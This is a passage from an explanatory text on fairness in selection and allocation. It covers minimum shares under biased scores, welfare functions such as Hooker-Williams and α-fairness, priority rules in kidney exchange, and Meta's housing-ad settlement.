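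Milder bias weakens the case for reserving a place. By their formula, with two equally large groups, many applicants and δ at 1, reserving one of two places raises the expected total only if β is below about 0.54. With four places, the threshold is about 0.77. At a β of 0.85, the rule would lower the expected total in both cases. This is because the rule changes the list only when no minority candidate has made it unaided, and with mild bias that often means no minority candidate in the pool was outstanding. They also prove that if reserving one place helps with a given number of finalists, it still helps with one more.

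The result is different when true values have a maximum, as exam marks do. In a large pool, the best people in both groups are close to the maximum, so even a small bias can push everyone in the minority off the list. For two equally large groups and two places, Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that reserving one place always helps if the bias keeps minority scores clearly below the maximum and the pool is large enough.

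### A proportional share works without knowing β

Celis and colleagues extend the model to longer lists and larger minimum shares. They assume two non-overlapping groups, each with true values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Their rule requires B's share of the top k positions to be at least B's share of the applicants, for every k. They prove that if all n places count equally, the expected true total falls short of the best possible by a fraction of order 1/n. For ranked lists whose top positions count most, the shortfall shrinks more slowly, roughly as 1/√n under the usual discount. The rule does not use β, and the result holds for any β below 1.

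This works for two reasons. First, multiplying every score in B by the same number doesn't change the order within B, so the observed scores still identify B's best members, and only the division of places between the groups is wrong. Second, if both groups have the same distribution of true values, B's share of the true top n is close to its share of the applicants, as it would be in a random draw. With 100 places, the chance that B has at least 15 fewer members in the true top 100 than its proportional share is at most about 1 percent. When B's true number differs from its proportional share, the rule swaps people close to the cut-off, whose true values are nearly equal.

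The table applies the model to 100 places and 1,000 applicants, half of them in B. The best possible total is 95.0.

| β | B's places by observed score alone | True total by observed score alone | True total with 50 places for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 50 | 95.0 | 94.9 |
| 0.85 | about 14 | 92.3 | 94.9 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 89.9 | 94.9 |

The minimum share costs about 0.05 percent of the total if there is no bias, and recovers nearly everything if there is.

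A designer who knew β could instead divide B's scores by it, which gives higher scores a larger bonus. Celis and colleagues prefer the minimum share because β is hard to estimate and training people out of their biases has had limited success. A minimum share also works against an evaluator who deliberately gives one group very low scores, whereas any fixed correction could turn out too small. It cannot stop a manager from interviewing the required candidates and then refusing to hire them.

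### The same scores with a different cause

In the ten-applicant school, giving B a second place loses the full 10 points if β is 1. The larger example loses almost nothing when β is 1 only because both groups then have the same scores.

Now suppose that the 1,000 applicants have the observed scores in the row for 0.85, but the test is accurate and B's true values run only from 0 to 0.85. Choosing by score alone gives a true total of about 90.3. Reserving 50 places for B lowers it to about 87.8, a loss of 2.8 percent. When the gap was a scoring error, the same rule raised the true total by 2.8 percent.

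The designer therefore cannot tell from the scores whether the transfer lowers the total value. If the gap is either entirely real or entirely an error, and the designer cares only about the total, the minimum share is worthwhile when the gap is more likely than not to be an error. If the gap is partly real, the best share lies between the two extremes. For example, if B's true values run up to 0.92 but its scores run only up to 0.85, the best number of places for B is about 31, compared with 14 by score alone and 50 under a proportional share. Choosing the minimum share therefore takes the same judgement about the gap as choosing θ.

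A real gap in performance can also have an unfair cause. *Strategic Costs of Perceived Bias in Fair Selection* (Celis, Huang and colleagues, 2025) models a contest that measures everyone accurately, between two groups with the same initial ability. Members of one group expect less from winning, perhaps because they expect lower pay afterwards, so they make less effort and get lower scores. A minimum share would lower the total score of those selected, because the scores are correct. The paper instead examines adding places and narrowing the difference in expected rewards, and calculates when each is the cheaper way to reach a target such as the four-fifths rule.

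The argument also needs the bias to be uniform within the group. Suppose the applicant who scored 75 has a true score of 75, but the one who scored 65 has a true score of 95. A minimum share of two still admits the applicant who scored 75, and the true total drops by 10. The applicant who scored 65 would have been the best choice, but no rule based on the order of scores within B can identify them.

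People who belong to two disadvantaged groups may have their scores reduced twice. If bias multiplies women's scores by 0.85 and poorer applicants' scores by 0.85, a poorer woman with a true score of 90 gets about 65, while a richer woman with the same true score gets 76.5. Richer women would then take most of the places reserved for women. *Selection in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (2022) argues for minimum shares for combinations of groups, such as poorer women.

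### What the experiments found

Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi tested their rule on scores from the 2009 entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology, which the lottery experiment also used. They treated the scores of 384,977 students as true values, drew 1,000 candidates at a time from distributions fitted to them, multiplied the women's scores by a bias factor β of 1, 0.5 or 0.25, and ranked the top 100. When β was below 1, a minimum share raised the true total as long as it didn't exceed the women's share of the candidates. When β was 1, it made little difference unless it was very high. A second test, on the citation counts of about nine million scientists, which are far more unequal, gave similar results.

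The researchers added the bias to the data themselves, so the experiments show how well the rule repairs this form of bias in realistic scores, but give no evidence that real evaluators are biased in this way.

A third test, closer to a real policy, simulated admission to 10,000 places. Women averaged 21 points in the exam and men 31. The researchers assumed that this gap was entirely an error and stretched the women's scores until the averages matched. A minimum share of women between 11 and 19.4 percent raised the average true score of those admitted, and 15 percent raised it most. Women were about 25 percent of the test-takers, so a proportional minimum would have lowered the average true score, even though the simulation assumed that women and men were equally good on average. This is probably because the theorem requires the whole distributions to match, and the men's scores were more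 spread out, with a standard deviation of 52 against 39 for women. The same difference in spread can make a bonus based on averages fall short.

Since 2018 the institutes have added places for women instead of reserving existing ones, aiming to make women at least 14 percent of each course without any man losing a place. In the simulation, this method always gave a lower average true score than a minimum share that admitted the same number of people.

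In simulations by Aminian and colleagues, an employer with 20 jobs saw one group's signals at 70 percent of their true size. Requiring equal hiring from both groups on average lowered the employer's payoff by less than 6 percent, measured in those reduced signals. If the reduction was an error, the true loss was smaller.

### Scores that are uncertain rather than too low

A group can also miss out because the institution knows less about its members. Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026), in *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*, consider a system that predicts, for example, each person's chance of having a disease, and gives scarce appointments to those with the highest chances. The predictions are right on average in both groups, but the system has poorer medical records for group B, so it rarely gives anyone in B a prediction far above the average. In one of their simulations, with appointments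 for 1 percent of the population, more than 80 percent of the people above the cut-off came from the group with better records.

B's scores aren't biased downward, so giving B more places corrects no error. B has as many sick people as A, but the system can't identify them, and most of the extra appointments go to healthy people. The next table gives results from two further simulations with different distributions of risk. About 23 people in 10,000 are ill in the first and about 36 in the second.

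| Rule | B's share of places, 1% capacity | Ill people found per 10,000, 1% capacity | B's share of places, 15% capacity | Ill people found per 10,000, 15% capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predictions first | none | 1.6 | under 20% | 11.7 |
| Equal number found in each group | just under 75% | 1.1 | 57% | 10.8 |
| Compromise | about 50% | 1.3 | about 48% | 11.2 |

The compromise maximises the sum of the logarithms of the two groups' benefits. When appointments are scarce, finding equally many ill people in each group reduces the total found by about 31 percent, and the compromise reduces it by 19 percent. With the larger capacity, the reductions are 8 and 4 percent.

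Bachmat and Livni Navon prove that the equal rule can lose almost all of the best total. In the worst case, it sends nearly all the appointments to a group about which the system has almost no information. With two equally large groups, the compromise always keeps at least half of the best total, minus a small allowance for prediction errors. They also propose comparing the number of ill people found in each group with the number the system could have found by giving that group every appointment. With two groups, this rule also keeps at least half of the best total.

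Uncertainty has the opposite effect when the institution ranks people by raw scores instead of predictions. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* models two groups with the same distribution of true quality, where each person's score is their true quality plus random error. The errors are larger for one group, so it has more very high and very low scores. If fewer than half of the applicants get in, choosing by raw score selects too many people from that group. An employer who knew the size of the errors would give that group's high scores less weight and select fewer people from it than from the other group.

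Suppose the groups are equally large, true quality has a standard deviation of 1, one group's scores are exact, and the other's have an error with a standard deviation of 1. The employer takes the top tenth.

| Rule | Selected from the noisier group | Selected from the other group | Average true quality of those selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest raw scores | 13.8% | 6.2% | 1.39 |
| Equal selection rates | 10% | 10% | 1.50 |
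| Best use of the scores, knowing the errors | 6.2% | 13.8% | 1.53 |

Selecting at equal rates gives better quality here than ranking by raw scores, and slightly worse quality than the informed choice. The paper proves that, in a single round of selection, equal rates always beat raw scores in this model. So the same transfer can raise or lower quality, depending on whether the institution has already allowed for uncertainty in the scores.

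*Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty* (2023) proposes a ranking that spreads the burden of uncertainty evenly across groups, so that suitable candidates in each group have the same chance of appearing, as in a fair lottery. The paper tests this ranking on US census data and Amazon search results.

### Measuring the bias

The most direct way to measure β is to compare evaluators' ratings of people who have the same record of achievement. This requires a record that the evaluators did not influence. Citation counts may be unsuitable because they may reflect the same prejudice as the ratings.

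Another method, the outcome test, compares how people perform after selection. If members of B must be better than members of A to get in, the members of B who only just get in should perform better than the members of A who only just get in. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives an example in which evaluators favour one group, mark down another, and admit the top 10 percent of applicants. The admitted members of the disfavoured group have an average 34 percent chance of success, against 18 percent for the favoured group. He also cites a study which found that, among the startups that interested one male investor, those led by women did better than those led by men.

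The test can miss a bias, or find one that isn't there. Suppose evaluators raise A's scores by b and lower B's by b. Let R be the reliability of the scores, meaning the share of their variation that reflects true quality, and let μ be a group's average quality. Then, among people right at the cut-off, B's average quality exceeds A's by

2bR + (1 − R)(μ_B − μ_A)

If R is 0.5, b is 0.5 and the groups have equal averages, the difference is 0.5 and the test detects the bias. If B's average is 1 lower, the difference is zero and the test misses it. If B's average is 1 lower and there is no bias, the difference is −0.5 and the test seems to show a bias in B's favour. The Employment Service's test showed a small gap in this direction, since a single formula slightly overestimated Black workers' performance.

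Institutions also seldom know who was exactly at the cut-off, and averages over everyone admitted can mislead. In an example from Kleinberg and Raghavan, two university departments each interview one majority and one minority candidate a year, and each candidate's quality is equally likely to be 1, 5, 9 or 13. The first department hires the minority candidate only if they are more than twice as good as the majority candidate, and the second only if they are more than three times as good. Minority hires average 10 in the first department and 9 in the second, more biased one. (They would average 10.3 in a department that hired the minority candidate whenever they were better.) The second department's average is lower because it hires a minority candidate only in years when the majority candidate's quality is 1, and then even a 5 is enough.

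Kleinberg and Raghavan also show how to estimate β from a record of past hires. If a firm hires one person a year from pools of the same composition, and N of its m hires are from the minority, the most likely value is

β = 1 / [q(m/N − 1)]^(1/(1+δ))

If the groups are equally large and 4 of 20 hires are from the minority, the estimate of β is 0.5 when δ is 1 and 0.71 when δ is 3. With δ at 1, the estimate would be 0.65 with 6 minority hires and 0.33 with 2. The formula also assumes that the groups have the same true values, so it cannot help anyone who doubts that.

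Comparing evaluators with each other avoids some of these problems. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes a method that uses many comparisons between pairs of people. Evaluator k sees the true score plus θ_k for one group and minus θ_k for the other, and the method estimates every θ_k together with the true scores. It can be used without knowing in advance which group is at a disadvantage.

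But comparisons alone show only how evaluators differ. If every evaluator marks B down by 5 points and A up by 5, they make the same choices as fair evaluators would if B were 10 points weaker. *OSCAR* (2026) proves a similar result for rankings of AI systems in which the judges and candidates come from the same two families. Equal candidates with neutral judges produce the same record as unequal candidates with judges whose leanings cancel the difference.

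Adding evaluators does not help if they share the bias. By Arbuzov's formula, k evaluators whose biases have correlation ρ remove as much bias as k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent evaluators. Twelve people trained so alike that ρ is 0.9 remove only as much as 1.1 independent evaluators. Their average score has much less random error than a single evaluator's, so the panel will look more reliable but be almost as biased.

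## Welfare functions that stop favouring the worse-off when the cost is too high

A designer can add minimum shares, bonuses or caps to a simple goal, such as the highest total score, or change the goal itself. A welfare function is a formula that combines everyone's benefits into a single number, and the institution picks the option with the highest number. If the formula gives extra weight to the worse-off, the institution will accept a lower total benefit to help them, and the formula determines how much lower.

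Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, argue that fairness constraints can equalise benefits but cannot promote a large overall benefit. A planner who uses a welfare function must state how much each person's gain should count. Chen and Hooker (2022), in *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization*, give the example of a bank that counts how much each mortgage would help the applicant, and so lends to some poorer applicants who are slightly more likely to default. The bank would not have to choose which groups to protect, but it would have to measure how much a loan helps each person, and the formula would not guarantee any group a particular share of the loans.

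### The price of fairness

The price of fairness is the fraction of the best possible total that a fairness rule gives up. The concept goes back to a 2011 paper by Dimitris Bertsimas, Vivek Farias and Nikolaos Trichakis. The price depends on the rule and the situation, and no low upper limit holds in general. For two common fairness rules, the guarantees that Bertsimas and his colleagues proved allow a loss close to the whole total, according to *Fairness-aware kidney exchange and kidney paired donation* (2025). A designer who wants a smaller loss can add a separate limit, such as the limit ε on total loss, or choose a welfare function whose loss cannot exceed a set amount.

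### Two patients and a threshold

In 2012 John Hooker and Paul Williams proposed a function of the second kind. It has one setting, Δ (delta), in the same units as the benefits. For two parties, the value of an option is

- twice the lower benefit, plus Δ, if the gap between the benefits is at most Δ
- the sum of the two benefits, if the gap is larger than Δ

The welfare function depends only on the worse-off party's benefit when the gap between the two parties is within the threshold Δ, and only on the total benefit when the gap is larger. Adding Δ in the first case makes the two formulas agree when the gap is exactly Δ.

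Suppose a hospital can choose between two treatment plans for two patients. The first plan gives them 10 and 2 extra years of healthy life, and the second gives them 7 and 3. Under the second plan, one patient gets three fewer years and the other gets one more.

| Plan | Gap | Value if Δ is 4 | Value if Δ is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 2) | 8 | 10 + 2 = 12 | 2 × 2 + 10 = 14 |
| (7, 3) | 4 | 2 × 3 + 4 = 10 | 2 × 3 + 10 = 16 |

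The hospital refuses the transfer when Δ is 4 and makes it when Δ is 10. The two plans tie when Δ is 6.

The function can also be written as

total + (Δ − gap), or just the total if the gap is larger than Δ

So the value always lies between the total and the total plus Δ. If the function prefers an option to the one with the best total, T₀, the chosen option's value must be at least T₀, so its total must be at least T₀ − Δ. The price of fairness is therefore at most Δ / T₀. With Δ at 4, the hospital could lose at most 4 of its 12 years, though in this case the function does not select the option that loses 2.

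The school can use the same function to allocate places if each group's benefit is the sum of its selected members' scores. Selecting by score alone gives B one place, and the benefits are 270 for A and 82 for B. Giving B a second place changes them to 185 and 157, which lowers the total by 10 and narrows the gap from 188 to 28. The school does this if Δ is more than 38. It never gives B a third place, because that would lower the total again and widen the gap to 127.

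The threshold has the awkward consequence that the hospital makes larger sacrifices for someone who is slightly behind than for someone who is far behind. Suppose Δ is 4 and a different plan would give two patients 8.9 and 3 years instead of 10 and 2. The worse-off patient would gain a year and the other would lose 1.1, but the hospital refuses because the remaining gap of 5.9 is above the threshold and the total would fall. If the patients had 12 and 9 years, however, the hospital would move them to 10 and 10, even though one would lose two years and the other would gain only one.

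*Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (Chen and Hooker, 2020) explains the reasoning with a medical case. Beyond a certain point, improving one patient's health takes extraordinary sacrifice from the other, so a large gap that remains after every reasonable transfer is a sign that closing it would take too much sacrifice. This reasoning fits a patient whom medicine can barely help, but it fits less well where a small sacrifice would narrow a large gap that is hard to close.

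### More than two parties

With n parties, the function becomes

lowest benefit + sum over everyone else of (their own benefit, or the lowest benefit + Δ, whichever is larger)

Every other party within Δ of the worst-off party counts as exactly Δ above it. Raising the lowest benefit by one unit therefore raises the function's value by one unit for the worst-off party and by one more for each other party in this band. By the same argument as before, the total can fall by at most (n − 1)Δ, so the limit on the loss grows with the number of parties. If the parties are groups, the designer counts each member separately and uses the group's benefit per person.

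A computer can maximise this function with integer programming, the technique that balanced the loss between groups in the committee of four. Write uᵢ for the benefit of party i and w for the lowest benefit. The program gives each party a switch δᵢ, which is 0 or 1, and a counted benefit vᵢ, and maximises (n − 1)Δ + Σ vᵢ under these conditions:

- uᵢ − Δ ≤ vᵢ ≤ uᵢ − Δδᵢ
- w ≤ vᵢ ≤ w + (M − Δ)δᵢ

M is a number at least as large as any possible gap. When δᵢ is 0, the second line forces vᵢ to equal w, which satisfies the first line only if party i is within Δ of the lowest. When δᵢ is 1, the first line forces vᵢ to equal uᵢ − Δ, which satisfies the second only if party i is at least Δ above the lowest. In the plan (10, 2) with Δ at 4, the counted benefits are 6 and 2, and their sum plus Δ is 12, as before. All the conditions are linear, so a designer can add a budget or a limit on places and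 give the problem to standard software.

### The parties that drop out of the formula

Chen and Hooker object that, among parties whose benefits are within Δ of the lowest, only the lowest benefit affects the welfare function's value. For example, with three people and Δ = 3, the outcomes (0, 0, 0) and (0, 3, 3) have the same value.

The school has the same problem. Once B has two places, its total of 157 is the lower one, and A's total does not affect the value as long as it is between 157 and 157 + Δ. The school could admit the applicants from A with scores of 85 and 80 instead of those with 95 and 90 without lowering the value.

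Hooker and Williams broke such ties by choosing the highest total. This rules out (0, 0, 0), but it ignores fairness among everyone except the worst-off. For example, it ranks (0, 1, 3) above (0, 1.5, 2), although the second-worst-off person does better in the latter.

Chen and Hooker instead maximise a series of functions, one after another. The original function comes first and fixes the lowest benefit, u₁. Holding that level, the program looks for the best second-lowest benefit, then the third, and so on. At step k it maximises

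(n − k + 1) × (uₖ or u₁ + Δ, whichever is smaller) + sum of every amount by which the remaining parties exceed u₁ + Δ

where uₖ is the kth lowest benefit. The process stops when the next party is more than Δ above the lowest, and the last step then settles everyone who remains. Between (0, 1, 3) and (0, 1.5, 2), the second step gives 2 × 1 = 2 and 2 × 1.5 = 3, so the second outcome wins. In the school, the second step simply maximises A's total, which brings back the applicants with 95 and 90.

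Chen and Hooker compared the two methods on a health-care problem from the 2012 paper. A health service with a fixed budget decides which of 33 groups of patients to treat, and the benefit is the expected number of quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which count a year in poor health as less than a full year. Dialysis patients are badly off without treatment, but their treatment is expensive because it is ongoing. Heart bypass surgery gives more QALYs for the money. Chen and Hooker warn that the cost data are too old to guide real decisions.

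| Δ, in QALYs | Dialysis groups treated (of 12), 2012 function | Average QALYs, 2012 function | Dialysis groups treated, series of functions | Average QALYs, series of functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 7.54 | 0 | 7.54 |
| 1 | 0 | 7.54 | 10 | 7.23 |
| 5 | 3 | 7.43 | 12 | 6.94 |
| 10 | 11 | 7.06 | 12 | 6.61 |
| 14 | 12 | 7.03 | 12 | 5.94 |
| 16 | 10 | 7.19 | 12 | 6.31 |

The series of functions moves money to dialysis at a much smaller Δ, because it gives weight to groups that are nearly as badly off as the worst. At a Δ of 14, the average is 21 percent below its best level, compared with 7 percent for the 2012 function. No pacemaker patient gets treatment at that Δ, even though pacemakers are relatively cheap, because without treatment these patients would still be better off than any other untreated group on the list.

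The last two rows show that a larger Δ does not always mean a larger loss. Chen and Hooker find that the solution above 14.5 is better than the one just below it on both the total and fairness, so a designer should try a range of values before choosing one.

They also tested the method on where to place emergency shelters. Some neighbourhoods were so far from every possible site that no value of Δ could help them much. A function based only on the worst-off would therefore have gained little from a larger Δ, while the series went on to help the next-worst neighbourhoods.

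### A test that these functions fail

Economists often judge welfare functions by the Pigou-Dalton principle, under which taking some benefit from a better-off person and giving the same amount to a worse-off person should never lower the function's value. The Hooker-Williams function satisfies this principle with two parties, because such a transfer leaves the total unchanged and narrows the gap, but it can violate the principle with three.

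Suppose Δ is 3 and three people have 0, 2 and 6. The person with 2 is within 3 of the lowest and counts as 3, so the value is 0 + 3 + 6 = 9. Moving one unit from the richest person to the middle one gives 0, 3 and 5. The middle person still counts as 3, so their gain adds nothing, while the richest person's loss counts in full and the value falls to 8. Chen and Hooker show that the later functions in their series can also fall after a transfer from a richer person to a poorer one.

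All of these functions satisfy a weaker principle proposed by Alain Chateauneuf and Patrick Moyes. It covers only transfers that take equal amounts from everyone above some level and give equal amounts to everyone below some level. Taking one unit from the richest person and giving half a unit to each of the others produces 0.5, 2.5 and 5. The value is then 0.5 + 3.5 + 5 = 9, the same as at the start. Chen and Hooker argue that a fair transfer should have this form because it should help the worst-off at least as much as anyone else.

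Even so, the series as a whole can choose the less equal of two outcomes with the same total. In Chen and Hooker's own example, Δ is 5 and four people can have (1, 2, 8, 9), (2, 3, 7, 8) or (1, 2, 3, 12). The first step gives these the values 24, 24 and 25, so it selects (1, 2, 3, 12) and fixes the lowest benefit at 1, which eliminates (2, 3, 7, 8). The third step then rejects (1, 2, 3, 12) in favour of (1, 2, 8, 9), which becomes the final choice. Both (1, 2, 8, 9) and (2, 3, 7, 8) add up to 20, but (2, 3, 7, 8) is better for the two worst-off people.

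### Exchange rates without a cutoff

Other welfare functions weigh gains against losses at every size of gap. A well-known family is α-fairness (alpha-fairness), which adds up

u^(1 − α) / (1 − α) for each person, or log u when α is 1

When α is 0, this welfare function is the plain total, and as α grows it approaches a rule that looks only at the worst-off. If a person with benefit uᵢ gains one small unit, a better-off person with benefit uⱼ can lose (uⱼ / uᵢ)^α units without changing the function's value. Bachmat and Livni Navon proposed a compromise for scarce medical appointments that maximises the sum of the logarithms of two groups' benefits, which corresponds to an α of 1. In the hospital's choice between (10, 2) and (7, 3), the transfer raises the function's value if α is above about 0.9.

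Generalised Gini functions sort the benefits from lowest to highest, multiply them by weights that never increase, and add up the results. With weights of 1 and ½, the value of the plan (10, 2) is 2 + 5 = 7 and that of (7, 3) is 3 + 3.5 = 6.5, so the hospital refuses the transfer. It would accept if the second weight were below ⅓.

For each function, the next table gives the most that the better-off of two people may lose for each small unit that the worse-off person gains.

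| Benefits at the start | Hooker-Williams, Δ = 6 | α-fairness, α = 1 | Generalised Gini, weights 1 and ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 2) | no limit until they are equal | 2 | 2 |
| (10, 2) | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| (50, 2) | 1 | 25 | 2 |

As the gap between the better-off and the worse-off grows, α-fairness allows larger sacrifices of total utility to help the worse-off, the Gini function allows them at the same rate, and the Hooker-Williams function stops allowing any. The Hooker-Williams function suits a designer who wants to protect total utility, but someone who thinks need grows with the gap would want sacrifices to increase instead.

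Chen and Hooker prefer Δ because it has a practical meaning. A health official can decide that patients within two years of the worst-off deserve priority, but has no obvious way to decide that α should be 1.5. However, Δ's meaning is less clear than it seems, because the health-care results changed a good deal when different functions used the same Δ.

*Optimizing Generalized Gini Indices for Fairness in Rankings* (Do and Usunier, 2022) applies the Gini functions to recommender systems, which rank films or songs for each user. The welfare function adds a value for users, based on how good their recommendations are, to a value for items, based on how much exposure each one gets. A setting divides the weight between the two.

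The Gini index measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same, towards 1, when one person has everything. Minimising the index alone can do harm, because it means choosing (2, 2), with an index of 0, over (10, 2), with an index of ⅓, even though nobody gains. A Gini welfare function with positive weights avoids this levelling down, since a loss to anyone lowers its value. For exposure, minimising the index and maximising the Gini function lead to the same result, because the total exposure in a set of rankings is constant and one item can lose only what others gain.

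The weights can also target a particular part of the distribution, such as the 10 percent of users with the worst recommendations. Do and Usunier tested this on film and music data with up to 15,000 users and items, and got better combinations of user benefit and equal exposure than the earlier methods they compared. They also prove that, with suitable weights, these functions can produce every ranking in which giving more to one worst-off share of the users or items, such as the bottom 10 percent, would mean giving less to another, such as the bottom half. Sums of the α-fairness type cannot produce all of these rankings.

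### Kidney swaps

Kidney exchanges have to decide how many transplants to give up for the sake of patients who are hard to match. More than 90,000 people were on the US waiting list for a kidney in 2025, according to *Optimizing for Fairness in Generalized Kidney Exchange* (2026). Some have a relative or friend who is willing to donate but whose kidney is incompatible. An exchange finds such patient-donor pairs whose donors can give to each other's patients. Most exchanges limit a swap to two or three pairs because surgeons operate on everyone in it at the same time, so that no donor can back out after their own patient has received a kidney. A donor who comes without a patient can start a longer chain, in which each patient's donor gives to the next patient.

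Doctors usually call patients highly sensitised if their antibodies make them incompatible with at least 80 percent of donors. Their median wait for a kidney is about three times that of other patients. *Price of Fairness in Kidney Exchange* (Dickerson, Procaccia and Sandholm, 2014) studied the national exchange run by the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), a non-profit organisation. Highly sensitised patients made up about 60 percent of its pool, but without priority they would have received only about three of the roughly ten matches in an average run of the program.

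Suppose the patient-donor pairs P, Q and R can swap kidneys in a circle, for three transplants. A highly sensitised patient, H, can swap only with P. P's donor has one kidney to give, so the exchange can arrange either the three-way swap or the swap between H and P. Choosing the swap with H reduces the number of transplants from three to two, a price of fairness of 33 percent, and leaves the patients in Q and R without a transplant.

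Dickerson and colleagues tested two rules. The first requires the exchange to match at least a chosen fraction of the highly sensitised patients it could match, then maximises the total. In the example, any fraction above zero forces the swap with H. The second multiplies the value of each transplant to a highly sensitised patient by 1 + β. The swap with H is then worth 2 + β, so it is chosen over the three-way swap if β is more than 1. This bonus works in the same way as bonus points in school admissions.

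### Small losses in theory, larger ones in practice

In a standard model of a very large pool, Dickerson and colleagues prove that even absolute priority for highly sensitised patients lowers the number of transplants by at most 2/33, or about 6 percent. With US blood type frequencies, the bound is about 1.5 percent.

The loss is small because nearly all the hard-to-match pairs in a large pool can be matched without reducing the total. The exceptions are pairs with a blood type O patient and a type AB donor. An O patient can accept only an O kidney, and an AB donor can give only to an AB patient. To include such a pair, the exchange has to replace a three-way swap with a two-way swap, which loses one transplant.

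*Balancing Lexicographic Fairness and a Utilitarian Objective with Application to Kidney Exchange* (McElfresh and Dickerson, 2017) adds donors without patients to this model. These donors never raise the bound, and the loss disappears once there is more than one of them for every eight pairs. *Fairness-aware kidney exchange and kidney paired donation* finds that the loss in large pools is typically below 1 percent, and concludes that real exchanges can impose fairness with very little loss.

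Data from the national exchange do not support that conclusion for pools of its size. Dickerson and colleagues reran the exchange's first 73 runs, from October 2010 to August 2013, giving highly sensitised patients absolute priority.

| Loss from absolute priority | Average run | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Number of matches | 0.55 | 4 |
| Share of matches | 4.1% | 33.3% |
| Share of the exchange's own weighted total | 2.8% | 19.0% |

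About half of the runs lost no matches. The worst percentage losses were large because the pools had at most a couple of hundred pairs, so a single missing match could be a tenth of the total. In simulated pools of 500 pairs with national data, the average loss was 0.7 percent. With a loss of about half a match per run, the number of highly sensitised patients matched rose from about three to a little under four.

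Most matches never lead to a transplant, because patients fall ill, find another donor or fail a later medical test. When Dickerson and colleagues allowed for this, with failure rates that varied widely between matches, some runs lost nearly 100 percent of their expected transplants because absolute priority forced the program to choose matches with a very small chance of success. Longer swaps, which are often needed to reach hard-to-match patients, make the problem worse. If each transplant has a 50 percent chance of going ahead and a swap needs all of them, a two-way swap produces 0.5 transplants on average and a three-way swap only 0.375.

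### A cap on the lost transplants

McElfresh and Dickerson show that both of the 2014 rules can, in the worst case, lose almost all of the possible transplants. A donor without a patient might be able either to start a chain of 20 transplants for easy-to-match patients or to give directly to one highly sensitised patient whose own donor matches nobody. A rule that requires choosing the highly sensitised patient produces one transplant instead of 20, a loss of 95 percent.

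Their own rule adapts the Hooker-Williams function. Write H for the benefit to highly sensitised patients and L for the benefit to everyone else. The value of a set of swaps is

- L + H − Δ, if L exceeds H by more than Δ
- 2H, if the two are within Δ of each other
- L + H + Δ, if H exceeds L by more than Δ

If the best value lies in the middle range, the exchange breaks ties in favour of the highest L. Unlike the Hooker-Williams function, this one always favours the same group, even when that group is ahead.

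The value is the total plus the difference H − L, with the difference capped at Δ in either direction. The value therefore differs from the total by at most Δ, and maximising it gives a total at most 2Δ below the maximum. In the example, the three-way swap has a value of 3 − Δ for any Δ up to 3, and the swap with H has a value of 2, so the exchange helps H if Δ is more than 1.

McElfresh and Dickerson tested the three rules on 314 UNOS exchanges from 2010 to 2016. They set Δ at a tenth of the best total, which caps the price of fairness at 20 percent, and the cap held in every case. The other two rules often exceeded 20 percent. When each match had an 80 percent chance of success or less, even the mildest settings of those two rules produced their largest possible losses.

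When matches were likely to fail, the capped rule helped no highly sensitised patients at all in some exchanges. The cap limits the loss without guaranteeing anything to these hard-to-match patients. A minimum fraction does guarantee them something, but it puts no limit on the loss, and the weighted rule provides neither protection. McElfresh and Dickerson leave the choice of rule to policymakers.

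The percentages also cover only one run. Q and R lose a transplant today but are easy to match, so they have a good chance in the next run, whereas H may wait years for another. Losing a match therefore probably harms an easy-to-match patient less than the single-run percentages suggest. McElfresh and Dickerson say that nobody had yet worked out how priority in one run affects each group over time.

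### What exchanges do now

The US national exchange uses priority points, which work like the weighted rule. When Dickerson and colleagues studied it, a committee of doctors and policymakers set the points. The current system, which dates from October 24, 2019, awards points on a sliding scale based on how sensitised the patient is, and also for the blood types of patient and donor, according to the national organ transplant network (OPTN, 2019). A patient left stranded by a failed exchange within the programme gets 1,000,000 points, presumably to outweigh everything else.

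The stated aims of giving hard-to-match patients priority were partly fairness and partly a higher total number of transplants. *An Early Look at the OPTN Kidney Paired Donation Pilot Program* lists better access for these patients, and also the need to stop hard-to-match pairs from dominating the pool, which happens if an exchange keeps removing the easy ones. UNOS's *KPD system priority points updated* says that the changes should increase the number of matches and transplants. If they do, priority for hard-to-match patients could raise the total over several years, even though it lowers the total in a single run. But points do not cap the loss in any particular run, as the capped rule was designed to do.

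Other methods try to avoid the loss. *Operational research approaches and mathematical models for kidney exchange* (2025) describes a result that longer chains can reach more highly sensitised patients without lowering other patients' chances. Often several sets of swaps produce the same best total, and the program picks one arbitrarily. *Optimizing for Fairness in Generalized Kidney Exchange* proposes a lottery among these sets instead, with probabilities that make the patients' chances as fair as possible. The lottery gives up no transplants, but it cannot help a patient like H, who is in none of the best sets.

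## Meta's housing ads: equal shares with fewer people reached

Some kidney exchange rules cap how many transplants can be lost for the sake of fairness. In 2022 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, agreed to a rule for housing ads that instead limits how far each group's share of an ad's views may differ from a target. The rule doesn't limit how many views or viewers the ad may lose.

The dispute began in 2018, when a US housing official accused Meta of violating the Fair Housing Act's ban on housing discrimination. The government objected both to the options advertisers used to choose an audience and to how Meta's software decided who in that audience saw an ad. In the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta denied wrongdoing but promised to build a "Variance Reduction System" that would make the mix of people who saw a housing ad more like the mix of people who could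 have seen it. It also paid a penalty of $115,054, the most the Act then allowed, and dropped a tool that found users similar to an advertiser's existing customers.

### How an ad drifts towards one group

Each time a user opens a page, Meta runs an auction among the ads aimed at that user. The ad with the highest total value wins:

total value = bid × estimated chance that the user responds + quality score

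Advertisers usually set only a budget, and Meta chooses the bid for each user. Meta acknowledges that people's interests and activity can affect which groups see an ad even when the advertiser doesn't target anyone by age, sex or zip code. If Meta's software predicts that men are more likely to click on an ad, it shows the ad to more men.

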